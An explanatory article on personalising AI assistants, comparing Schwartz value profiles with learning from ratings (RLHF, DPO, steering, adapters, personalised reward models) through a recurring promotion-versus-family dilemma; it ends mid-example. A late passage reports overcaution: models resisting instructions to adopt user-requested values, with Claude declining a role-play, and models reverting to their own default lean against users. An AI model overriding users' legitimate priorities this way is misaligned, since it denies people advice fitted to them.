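# Personalising AI assistants by value profile or by learning from feedback

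## What an assistant can learn about a person

Personalising an AI assistant means changing how it replies according to who is asking. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and that developers then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. The two main ways to fit a model to one person are to give it a description of what the person values and to let it learn from how the person rates its replies and chooses between them. Researchers have built working versions of both, but they disagree about which captures more of what matters to a person and about how far an assistant should adapt to one person.

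Suppose a user asks whether to take a promotion that would leave less time with their children. The answer depends partly on facts, such as the hours, the pay and the children's ages. But two parents in identical circumstances could answer differently without either being mistaken, because one cares more about getting ahead at work and the other about being home at bedtime. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) start from questions like this. They argue that advice often has no single correct answer, yet the dominant training methods produce one way of behaving for every user.

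They also had a language model sort 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to count such questions. Only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between two values. That is about one opening request in 435, so the promotion question is not typical of what people type into a chatbot. The count leaves out conflicts that surface later in a conversation or inside an ordinary task. With so few cases, the true share of advice requests that contain a conflict could be anywhere from 17 to 35 per cent.

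### Values, preferences and feedback

A *value* is a broad, lasting goal that guides a person across situations, such as security or care for others. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option over another: stated if the person says it, revealed if someone reads it from what the person chooses. *Feedback* is narrower still, and covers a person's ratings of an assistant's replies or choices between them. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, also separate values from beliefs, which concern what a person takes to be true. (A parent who expects the new job to last only a year has a different belief about it, and perhaps the same values as everyone else.)

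In the promotion case, the parent's values might include both achievement and caring for family. The parent's preference might be to take the job rather than turn it down. The feedback might be a thumbs-up on a reply that suggested asking for shorter hours, which could reflect the reply's advice, warmth or short length.

Inferring a value from a choice is hard because different values can lead to the same choice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, includes a case similar to the promotion question, in which someone stuck in a dead-end job gets a better-paid offer from a company with questionable ethics. Refusing fits universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and accepting fits achievement. But the study also gives an achievement reason for refusing, which is that it shows self-control and protects a reputation, and a universalist reason for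 accepting, which is that joining the company brings the influence to press for better conduct. Similarly, one parent may take the promotion for the status and another to pay for the children's education, and an assistant that sees only the choice cannot tell which parent it is dealing with.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Most of the research on value profiles uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), he derives values from three requirements that every human group faces: meeting people's biological needs, coordinating with one another, and surviving as a group. Because these requirements are universal, Schwartz expects people in any culture to recognise the resulting values.

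The theory arranges values in a circle. One action can serve two neighbouring values, but pursuing a value gets in the way of those far from it on the circle. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of defying authority, which serves both self-direction and stimulation but works against conformity. The order also depends partly on whether a value concerns outcomes for oneself or for other people or institutions, and on whether it expresses growth or protection against threat.

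The circle is continuous, like a colour wheel, so the number of values depends on how finely one divides it. Schwartz's original 1992 theory had ten. The 2012 version has nineteen, which fall into four families, with three values on the borders between them.

| Family | What its values emphasise | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | The welfare of others | Benevolence (caring, dependability); universalism (concern, tolerance, nature) |
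| Conservation | Order, self-restraint, avoiding change | Security (personal, societal); tradition; conformity (rules, interpersonal) |
| Self-enhancement | One's own success and influence | Achievement; power (resources, dominance) |
| Openness to change | New ideas, actions and experiences | Self-direction (thought, action); stimulation |
| On a border | Elements of both neighbouring families | Humility (self-transcendence and conservation); hedonism (openness and self-enhancement); face, meaning one's public image (self-enhancement and conservation) |

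The promotion appeals to achievement and to power over resources. Time with the children appeals to benevolence–caring, which the theory defines as devotion to the welfare of one's own group and places in the opposite family of values. The theory therefore predicts that the parent will feel pulled both ways, but it doesn't determine which value should take priority. Schwartz and colleagues warn that distances around the circle may be unequal, so the value directly opposite another is not necessarily the one in sharpest conflict with it. They also call the position of universalism–nature uncertain.

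### The questionnaire

Schwartz and colleagues built the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to measure a person's priorities. Its current form has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values. Each item is a one-sentence description of a person who finds something important, such as having a good time (hedonism) or never annoying anyone (conformity). Respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Schwartz reasons that people can recognise their own values in a description of somebody else even if they have never put those values into words. Nine in ten respondents finish in four to eight minutes.

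In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the instrument on 53,472 people in 32 language versions. It measured fifteen of the nineteen values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most of them. That is a good result for a short survey, but measurement of the other two values was less reliable, and a profile built from three answers per value will always be coarse.

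Scoring takes two steps. The researcher averages the three answers for each value, and then subtracts the person's own average across all the items. The second step, centring, matters more than it might seem. Take two parents:

- The first marks high numbers everywhere, with an average of 5.0. Achievement comes to 5.0 and benevolence–caring to 5.7. After centring, achievement scores 0.0 and caring +0.7.
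- The second is sparing, with an average of 3.2. Achievement comes to 4.3 and caring to 3.7. After centring, achievement scores +1.1 and caring +0.5.

The first parent's raw score for achievement is higher than the second's, but the order reverses when the scores are centred, and only the second parent puts achievement above caring for family. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, quote Schwartz's reason for the correction: "It is the tradeoffs between relevant values that influence behavior and attitudes". GESIS, a German social-science institute, recommends the same correction for a 21-item version of the survey whenever researchers compare people's priorities, because some people use the top of the scale more than others.

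Borg and Bardi doubt that a person's average rating reflects only a habit of marking high or low. Someone who rates every value as unimportant may not be guided much by values, and someone who rates many of them highly may be guided by values more than most people. Centring removes that difference. The relative score seems right for a question like the promotion, where two values compete, but it doesn't show whether this parent wants advice in terms of values.

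The PVQ also leaves out context on purpose. Schwartz accepts that a person's priorities in a setting such as work or family may vary around their general ones. Researchers can, he notes, reword the instructions to measure a single setting, but the promotion question involves two.

### Learning from ratings

The other way of fitting an assistant starts from feedback, and its standard form is a method for fitting one assistant to everybody. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays it out, developers go through three steps:

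1. They train a language model until it can follow a user's questions.
2. They collect people's choices between replies and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score for how much people will like the reply.
3. They have the assistant generate replies, score these with the reward model, and adjust the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

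RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The promotion question has no checkable answer, so preference feedback can influence the reply more.

The reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to people's choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

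P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If reply A, "take the promotion", scores 1.5 and reply B, "turn it down", scores 0.5, the gap is 1. Since σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.73, the model predicts that 73 people in 100 will choose A. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

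Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. In the form given in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the model that training started from.

### What pooling does to disagreement

The formula has no term for the person, though researchers have since added one in reward models specific to a user. When 73 people in 100 prefer the reply "take the promotion", the reward model scores it 1 higher than the other reply. The third step of RLHF then pushes the assistant towards that reply for all 100 people, including the 27 who would have chosen the other. DPO has the same limitation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that DPO replaces an explicit reward with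 an implicit one and still has no theory of whose preferences count.

With three or more replies, pooling can even favour one that most people do not rank first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) draws on a proof that standard RLHF ranks options as a Borda count does, a voting rule under which an option earns a point each time a voter places it above another. The paper's example has five people ranking three colours, which are replaced here with three replies to the parent. Two people rank "ask for shorter hours" first, "take it" second and "turn it down" last. The other three rank "turn it down" first, "ask for shorter hours" second and "take it" last. The compromise, "ask for shorter hours", wins with 7 points, against 6 for "turn it down" and 2 for "take it", even though three of the five people rank "turn it down" first. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model for these fifteen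 pairwise choices gives the compromise a 58 per cent chance of beating "turn it down", though only 40 per cent of the group prefer it.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that this averaging will dilute a large group's strong preference and smooth away a small group's unusual one. But the result depends on how developers collect the labels. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), RLHF respects the majority on each pair of options if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

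This does not show which way a given assistant will lean on the promotion, and test results so far conflict. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, collected 5,728 real dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit, labelled the main value behind each option, and had three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash) pick one option per dilemma. The researchers sorted the values into four groups that correspond closely to Schwartz's families. All three models were less likely to pick options that served benevolence and connection than options that served growth, achievement or security. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5 per cent of the picks unchanged, so position explains little of the pattern. On this evidence, an assistant would more likely advise the parent to take the promotion.

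Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, found a different pattern in three open models, Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They staged ten-turn conversations and estimated the balance of values from the models' internal activity rather than from forced choices. Without steering, the models leaned towards universalism over power and self-direction over security. Poole and Jahanbakhsh likewise found it hardest to align replies with profiles that put power and achievement first, and conjecture that models have cautious, prosocial defaults. Such defaults would favour the children over the promotion.

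The studies agree that models rank novelty and independence above security. They disagree on how models rank self-advancement against care for others, which is the conflict in the promotion question. Differences between the tests may explain this. Universalism concerns the welfare of everyone and benevolence the welfare of those close by, so a model could favour universalism and still undervalue an evening at home. The lean towards universalism was also small compared with the variation between scenarios in two of Liscio and colleagues' three models. None of these studies separates the effect of pooled feedback from that of the text a model first learns from, which also carries values, and all of them used models older than the leading assistants of late 2026. There seems to be good evidence that models favour some values over others, but not for which way they lean between family and career.

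A model's lean toward one value over another does not reliably disappear when users make their own priorities clear. Liscio and colleagues had a second model play a user who pressed for one of two competing values, and the assistant's replies generally shifted toward that value. This reversed the average lean between universalism and power, but not the stronger lean between self-direction and security. When the researchers also steered the assistant against the user, its replies in most cases favoured the value the model had originally leaned toward.

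### Where the information comes from

An assistant needs information about the user to do better than the pooled answer. A questionnaire such as the PVQ gives scores like those of the two parents above. Written instructions contain whatever the user thinks to mention, such as a preference for blunt advice. Ratings show which replies the user liked. Chat history may hold the most revealing detail, such as three complaints in a month about missing school events. Yun and colleagues treat it as one of the richest sources available. They had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then had a model infer each person's PVQ scores from the messages. Demographic facts such as age, gender and employment support only a guess based on what similar people tend to want.

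PRISM, the dataset used by Kirk and colleagues, gathers several kinds of information from the same people. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, gave their demographic details, described in two to five sentences how an AI should behave, and wrote a statement of their own values. They then talked to several models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers had GPT-4o condense this material into a short written profile of each person. They also trained a model on the ratings to learn a *user embedding* for each person, which is a list of numbers the model uses to adapt to that person. A user could read and correct the profile, but not the embedding.

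Commercial assistants mostly rely on text about the user to personalise their answers. In May 2026, Kirk and colleagues called personalisation a standard feature of services with hundreds of millions of users, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They reported that these systems typically insert information about the user into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Yun and colleagues add that many chatbots keep a memory of the user, and that some search stored material for passages relevant to the current request and add these to the prompt. The underlying model stays the same for everyone. If the parent has told such an assistant about the children, the model receives this as a line of text alongside the question about the promotion.

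## The case for measuring a person's values and acting on them

An assistant can learn from a stored note that a parent has young children or shares custody, but not how much the parent values evenings at home compared with a better job. The parent's past ratings may not show this either. If the parent has rated forty replies about recipes, spreadsheets and a holiday in Portugal, none of those ratings involved a choice between work and family. People often ask for advice because something new has come up, so an assistant may have the fewest useful ratings for the questions where personal priorities matter most.

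Supporters of this approach argue that values carry over to new situations. Someone who puts caring for family well above achievement will probably do so whether the question is a promotion, a move abroad or a grandparent's illness. Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe signals from particular interactions as "fragmentary and situationally bound". Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of training on preferences in *VALUEFLOW*. They say it tends to capture surface-level choices that depend on context, while values explain why a person makes those choices.

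A questionnaire has practical advantages too. It works before the user has rated anything, and its answers concern values directly. And because Schwartz's theory has a fixed list of defined values, a language model can look for the same values in a question that the survey measured in the person. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had already applied this idea to social media: a language model labelled the values in each post, and a set of weights on those values ranked the feed. (Researchers can also infer a profile from a person's ratings, as Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) do in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, but the argument here is about values that people report themselves.)

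There is some evidence that measured values help predict other opinions and values, though little of it concerns individuals. Kim and colleagues built value profiles of 22 demographic groups from 5 per cent of a set of opinion-survey data, then had models use the profiles to predict each group's most common answers. Compared with telling the model only which group it was, this raised average accuracy from 56.6 to 59.1 per cent for one model and from 51.2 to 55.7 per cent for another. *Value Faces* (2026), which studied the values people show in conversation, found that conversations scoring high on one value tended to score slightly higher on its neighbours on Schwartz's circle (average correlation 0.26) and lower on its opposites (−0.17). A person's score on one value therefore gives some information about the others. But the study is about how people present themselves differently across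 relationships, which fits Schwartz's caution that priorities vary between settings.

### Profiles and test questions

Poole and Jahanbakhsh built a working system based on this argument. They aim to match the priorities in a reply to those in the user's profile, rather than to predict what the user would choose.

The profiles came from 959 people, a nationally representative US sample, who had completed the PVQ. Each profile is a list of nineteen centred scores, so a negative score is below that person's own average. Many profiles were alike, so the researchers kept 152, choosing for each value eight people who ranked it highest and whose profiles differed as much as possible. This gives unusual priorities as much weight as common ones, so the average results don't describe the average American.

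Language models wrote 1,501 first-person dilemmas, about a dozen for each of 132 pairs of values from different families, along with a short answer for each side. In one, the writer has won a six-month residency to document street vendors, but also coordinates medicine deliveries for three older neighbours and gives a sister's newborn twins their late-evening bottle. Other models then discarded dilemmas in which the two sides didn't really conflict or the wording favoured one of them. The researchers used most of the dilemmas for training and held back 132 for the main results. Each method of personalising produced one reply to each of these 132 dilemmas for each of the 152 profiles, or 20,064 replies per method.

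### Choosing the values for one question

Nineteen values are too many for one piece of advice, and most have nothing to do with any given question. The system therefore has a language model give each value a relevance score, r, of 1 if it is central to the question, 0.5 if the connection is partial and 0 if there is none. It multiplies this by the person's centred score, u:

s = u × r

The two values with the highest s become the targets. If every value has a relevance of 0, as in a request to convert miles to kilometres, the system leaves the reply alone. Here is the calculation for a parent deciding on the promotion:

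| Value | Parent's score (u) | Relevance (r) | Result (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence–caring | +0.9 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Achievement | +0.4 | 1 | +0.40 |
| Security–personal | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Power–resources | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.40 |

The system picks caring and achievement as the targets. It also chooses at most two relevant values with negative scores to play down, in this case security and power over resources. The assistant should then say more about the children and the parent's career, and less about the pay rise.

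That is useful, but it doesn't resolve this parent's main conflict. The prompt says the person "STRONGLY values" both targets and omits their scores, so nothing in it shows that caring comes first, except perhaps the order of the names. A description of the full profile would have preserved the difference. The version Poole and Jahanbakhsh used for comparison describes a score of +0.9 as "moderately prioritize" and +0.4 as "near average".

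The formula also works poorly for people who care little about anything the question raises. If a parent scores −0.2 on caring, −0.5 on achievement, −0.1 on security and −0.8 on power over resources, all four products are negative, while the fifteen irrelevant values score zero. As written, the formula would pick two of those fifteen, and the parent might get advice about the promotion based on tradition and hedonism. The paper's appendix describes the targets as "scenario-relevant" values, which suggests that the system excludes irrelevant ones, but the formula in the main text ranks all nineteen. Excluding them wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the system would then choose security and caring and tell the model that the parent strongly values both, when the parent ranks both below average.

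An irrelevant target could do real damage. Kim and colleagues found that instructing models to express a value shifted their replies about as much on unrelated questions as on related ones. A model given an irrelevant value will probably express it anyway, which is also a good reason to have a relevance step.

### From chosen values to a reply

The simplest way to use the targets is to put them in the prompt. The model receives the names and short definitions of the values to emphasise and play down, with an instruction not to name them. In every condition, including the one without personalisation, the model must also clearly recommend one side in two to four sentences.

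The second method is *activation steering*. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that influence the next word. Steering adds another list of numbers to them while the model is writing. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, a study of organisational values, give the basic formula:

h ← h + αv

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, v for the direction that corresponds to a value, and α for the strength of the push. To find the direction for caring, researchers run the model on replies that express caring and replies that don't, then calculate how the activations typically differ. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used about 137 pairs of replies per value. For the parent, they would add the caring and achievement directions together across several of the model's middle and later layers. The model stays unchanged, and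 removing the directions restores its usual behaviour.

The third method trains an *adapter* for each value. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The researchers used DPO, which normally learns from pairs of replies that people have compared. Here, the "preferred" reply is the one that expresses the value, and the "rejected" reply is the one from the other side of the dilemma. Language models wrote both replies and labelled the values in them, and no person chose between them. DPO can therefore train a model to express priorities that came from a questionnaire. The choice of training algorithm is separate from the choice of how to learn about the person, so a supporter of value profiles has no reason to object to preference training as such.

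Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect two targets to be enough because a push towards caring should also raise neighbouring values and lower opposing ones. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the activations of several models. Steering towards one value did tend to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones when the directions were calculated from differences in activations. When the directions were optimised to produce a particular behaviour, the target value rose about as much, but the effects on other values were much less predictable. The match to Schwartz's circle was also weaker in models trained to follow instructions, with the best method's correlation falling from 0.51 to 0.33. Poole and Jahanbakhsh steered an instruction-trained model, so the side effects they rely on may be fairly weak.

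Isolating a single value is also hard. When Mittal and colleagues contrasted replies that followed all of a workplace scenario's values with replies that violated them, the directions for different values were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.91 to 0.94 in the cases they illustrate (1 means the same direction). They had mostly found a direction for complying in general. Contrasts that changed one value at a time reduced the overlap but still didn't allow each value to be controlled independently. The dilemmas in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study may avoid most of this problem, since both replies in a pair are defensible advice and neither is simply a violation.

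### How closely the replies matched the profiles

Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured the match by having a separate language model rate how strongly each reply expressed each relevant value, from 1 to 6. They then calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile, which is 1 if both have the values in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For the parent in the table above, a reply that scores 5 on caring, 4 on security, 3 on achievement and 2 on power has a correlation of 0.8. A reply that urges the promotion, with 5 on achievement, 4 on power, 3 on security and 2 on caring, has a correlation of −0.4.

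The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with further runs on Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A language model also graded from 1 to 5 how well each reply's reasoning supported its recommendation.

| Method | Llama: match | Llama: logic | Qwen: match | Qwen: logic | Gemini: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 | 0.096 | 4.07 | 0.064 |
| Demographics in prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 | 0.083 | 4.01 | 0.067 |
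| Full profile in prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 | 0.399 | 2.90 | 0.214 |
| Selected values in prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 | 0.541 | 3.49 | 0.354 |
| Steering alone | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.343 | 3.24 | – |
| Steering plus selected values | 0.478 | 3.16 | 0.543 | 2.74 | – |
| Adapter alone | 0.377 | 3.70 | 0.249 | 3.98 | – |
| Adapter plus selected values | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.593 | 3.30 | – |

Telling the model the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity made almost no difference. This supports asking individuals about their values, at least compared with using these demographics instead.

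The selected values worked better than the full profile on all three models. The researchers credit both the choice of relevant values and the contrast between values to emphasise and values to play down. One of their checks suggests that the contrast matters a great deal. When they removed the values to play down from the prompt, the match on Llama dropped from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile. (The check used half as many replies, so its starting figure differs slightly from the table.) Knowing that this parent cares little about money may help as much as knowing that the parent cares about family and success.

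Combining the prompt with an adapter gave the best match on both models where the researchers could try it. Mittal and colleagues found something similar with steering. When told which values applied, Mistral-7B complied with all of them in 72.1 per cent of workplace scenarios, and adding their steering direction raised this to 75.2 per cent. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) points to a possible reason. It found that a model's internal processes for expressing a value with and without prompting only partly overlap, so changing the model's internals might add something that a prompt doesn't.

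The adapters' extra benefit may shrink as models get better at following instructions. On Qwen, the prompt alone reached 0.541 and the adapter added only 0.05, compared with 0.15 on Llama. All three models are small or lightweight and well behind the leading assistants of late 2026. If stronger models respond to value prompts as readily as Qwen did, developers may have little reason to maintain nineteen adapters.

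Replies that better matched a person's values mostly had lower logic scores. In the clearest failure, a steered and prompted reply to the residency dilemma warns that "staying with the residency" could mean missing the chance to create something impactful, then recommends the residency. But the automatic grader may have been too harsh on some replies. When 52 people graded a sample, their average score fell from 4.10 without personalisation to 3.88 with the adapter and selected values, while the automatic score fell from 3.97 to 3.41. The human graders agreed poorly with one another, so their figures are rough too, and they didn't grade any steered replies, which had the lowest automatic scores.

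### What human readers noticed

The match scores depend on relevance labels and ratings of the replies, both of which come from language models. The same labels help determine the targets and which values count in the score, so a misreading of the question could go unnoticed. People agree only moderately on which values a text expresses (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025, *Whose Values?*, cited by Poole and Jahanbakhsh), so any such rating is uncertain.

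The researchers therefore had 51 people rate the values in 510 replies, half of them unpersonalised and half written with the selected values in the prompt. On the six-point scale, the average for the targeted values rose by 0.19, from 4.44 to 4.62 after rounding. Ratings of other values barely moved. The increase is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it is small, perhaps because the unpersonalised replies already expressed the targeted values fairly strongly. Readers might have noticed a bigger difference with the adapter, which had a larger effect on the automatic measure, but this study didn't include it.

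Neither human study tested whether people preferred the personalised replies, found them more useful or made better decisions with them. The participants had all filled in the PVQ, so the researchers could have asked them whether each reply suited them, but chose not to because the answers would also have reflected qualities of the reply other than its values. That choice makes sense for measuring how well a model expresses a profile, but it leaves the main practical claim untested. A parent could receive advice that fits their profile closely and still find it less helpful than the standard answer. The dilemmas were also synthetic, and real requests for advice are often shorter and leave out one side of the conflict.

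### People who put power and achievement first

The average match hides large differences between users. These are the results on Llama for people with four different top values:

| User's top value | No personalisation | Full profile | Selected values | Adapter plus selected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power–dominance | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
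| Benevolence–caring | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Universalism–nature | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

A parent who prizes achievement would get a worse fit from every version than one who prizes caring. Describing the full profile hardly helped people who put dominance first, and the gap between them and people who put nature first widened from 0.28 to 0.38. The gap narrowed to 0.20 with the adapter and selected values. This suggests that a commercial assistant that relies on a plain description of a user's values could serve some people much better than others. The problem may be milder in other models. On Gemini, the selected values gave a match of 0.375 for people with socially focused values and 0.330 for those with personally focused ones.

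Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect cautious, prosocial defaults, but these are probably only part of the explanation. The match was also only 0.42 for people who put personal security first, a value that a cautious model seems unlikely to resist. Kim and colleagues did find direct signs of resistance in some of the ten models they tested. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet expressed almost as much benevolence and universalism as usual even when instructed to strongly reject those values, while Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed a great deal.

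Some of this resistance may be deliberate. Claude declined to answer as someone who rejects the well-being of people close to them, on the grounds that this could normalise harmful attitudes. An ambitious parent who wants advice that gives proper weight to their career is asking for much less. A developer would need to reduce the resistance to the parent's request without removing it for the first request.

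### How strongly a value should count

A profile records how strongly a person holds each value, and a parent who scores +0.9 on caring and +0.8 on achievement might reasonably want different advice from one who scores +0.9 and +0.4. Kim and colleagues studied whether models can express a value at a requested strength. They used four levels, from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values", and tested 32 values from Schwartz's theory and three other moral frameworks on 500 prompts.

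Measuring how strongly a text supports or opposes a value was difficult. When different models scored the same texts from −10 to 10, they often disagreed even on whether a text supported or opposed the value. The researchers got steadier results by having a model rank each reply among five other texts whose strength they had already estimated. When human evaluators chose between two texts, their choices agreed with the estimated strengths 85 per cent of the time.

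With this measure, many values moved up and down roughly as requested, but conformity hardly changed in either direction, and hedonism rose on request but was hard to lower. Prompts gave more control than changes to the model's internals. On Qwen3-32B, activation steering shifted some values only slightly. When the researchers told two models to express strong benevolence only at the start of a 100-turn conversation, the replies gradually drifted back towards neutral. An assistant would therefore probably need to receive the profile again during a long conversation.

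Requests for several values at once are closest to the parent's situation. When asked for more of one value and less of a similar one, models produced roughly that mixture. When the two values were opposed, models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. With five values at different strengths, the one marked strongest largely determined the result. Caring and achievement belong to opposite families, so a model told to value caring strongly and achievement slightly might advise the parent to stay at home. That could be the right advice for someone with +0.9 for caring and +0.4 for achievement, but the parent has +0.9 and +0.8, so the model would be treating a close decision as an easy one.

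## The case for learning from a person's ratings and choices

A person's choices can show how evenly family and career are balanced. If the parent picks the reply that favours the children about half the time, a model fitted to those choices will predict something close to 50 per cent, and the assistant can treat the promotion as a close decision. (A parent who clicks at random would produce the same figure, so a close balance and carelessness can look alike.)

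The broader argument is that feedback can go wrong in fewer ways. A value profile helps only if the survey is accurate, the system picks the relevant values and the reply applies them well. With feedback, the person judges the finished reply. This requires no theory of values, so it can capture preferences that Schwartz's list leaves out, such as a liking for dry humour or impatience with caveats. Kirk and colleagues note that ratings can also reveal preferences that people never put into words. Survey answers stay fixed until the person retakes the survey, but feedback keeps arriving. If someone starts a busier job and begins to prefer shorter replies, their next few ratings will show it.

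The main difficulty is that one person gives few ratings. Standard reward models learn from thousands of comparisons or more. As *PerSPL* (2026) points out, a user has to read and compare replies to produce each one, so developers must model a new user from a handful. Training a separate model for each person is impractical with so little data. This approach took about 25 times as much data to match the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). Researchers therefore use everyone's ratings to learn how people tend to differ, and the individual's few ratings only to work out where that person fits.

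### An embedding built from shared parts

Li, Zhou and colleagues took this approach in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), which introduced personalised DPO. Each person gets a user embedding, which in the version that Kirk and colleagues trained has this form:

e_i = V · w_i

V is a bank of components that all users share, and w_i is a short list of weights that set how much of each component goes into person i's embedding. If one component makes replies warmer and another makes them blunter, a person with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would get mostly warm replies. In practice, a component may not match any trait that people could name. The embedding goes before the user's prompt and works rather like a ten-word instruction written in numbers. It takes up ten tokens, which are the word-sized pieces of text that a model reads.

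Training adjusts the assistant, the components and the weights together. For each recorded choice, let m be the margin that ordinary DPO tries to widen between the preferred reply and the rejected one. The quantity to minimise is:

loss = −α log σ(m_i) − (1 − α) log σ(m_0)

Here m_i uses the person's own embedding and m_0 uses a generic embedding for users in general. When α is 1, the assistant learns only from which person made which choice, and when α is 0, the formula reduces to ordinary DPO. The generic part matters because newcomers receive the generic embedding until the developers have trained one for them. A parent who signed up yesterday would therefore get the same advice as every other newcomer.

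Pooled training is also a strong alternative. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different tastes tend to ask different questions, so a pooled model can adapt to people indirectly. For example, it might learn that people who ask about bedtime routines like warm, practical replies, even with no other information about them. This may be one reason why individual embeddings added little to pooled training in Kirk and colleagues' human test.

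### A hidden variable that the model can ignore

An embedding for each known user does nothing for a stranger. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, tackled this by training a second network, an encoder, to read a few of a person's comparisons and infer a hidden variable, z, that stands for whatever makes this person's choices differ from other people's. The reward model then scores replies in light of z:

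P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

If half of all users like detailed replies and half like short ones, a pooled model scores both kinds the same. An encoder given three comparisons in which someone chose the short reply can set z to reflect that preference. The method needs only a record of which comparisons came from the same person, not demographic details. The encoder also produces a range of plausible values for z, so the system can ask for another comparison when that range is too wide. Poddar and colleagues reported that their reward models outperformed earlier methods by 10 to 25 per cent on language data.

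However, the training objective can produce a model that makes no use of z. The objective rewards accurate predictions but penalises the encoder for moving z away from a default distribution shared by all users. This penalty stops the encoder from inferring too much from a few clicks. But if the reward model can predict most choices from the text of the replies alone, the easiest way to meet the objective is to leave z at the default for every user.

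Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this happens. They simulated four types of user, each of which always chose the reply that GPT-4 scored higher on one quality: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or obedience. None of the numbers in z varied meaningfully between users at any setting they tried, so the result was in effect a pooled model.

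Their remedy uses an imaginary opposite for each user. They take a person's comparisons and swap every chosen reply with the rejected one. If z carries real information about preferences, the swapped record should produce roughly the mirror image of the original z. In a collapsed model, it produces the same z. Kim and Kim therefore trained the encoder to give mirrored results, and made some further changes to how the model forms and uses z. These are the accuracies for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

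| Constructed users | Pooled model | Hidden variable | Hidden variable with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, who disagree about dogs and cats | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Two types, helpfulness or honesty | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Four types | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |

The original method works almost perfectly on the pets, where there is one prompt and the disagreement is plain. On the two types in the middle row, z had not collapsed, since 88 per cent of its numbers varied between users. Yet accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, so avoiding collapse is evidently not enough to make predictions much better. The swaps helped most with four types, but 61.6 per cent accuracy is still modest for users who always follow a fixed rule.

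### Weights on shared rewards

Shenfeld and colleagues chose a simpler structure, which they call reward factorisation. A person's reward for a reply is a weighted sum of a few base rewards:

r_i = λ_i · φ

The base rewards, φ, score a reply on several qualities and are the same for everyone. The weights, λ_i, are specific to person i. As in the pooled case, the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two replies' rewards into the probability that the person prefers one to the other.

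Take two replies to the promotion question, one that appeals to caring for the children and one that appeals to ambition. Suppose that the care reply scores 1 higher on appeal to care and 1 lower on appeal to ambition, so that the difference in φ is (+1, −1). Suppose also that there are only two types of parent, equally common:

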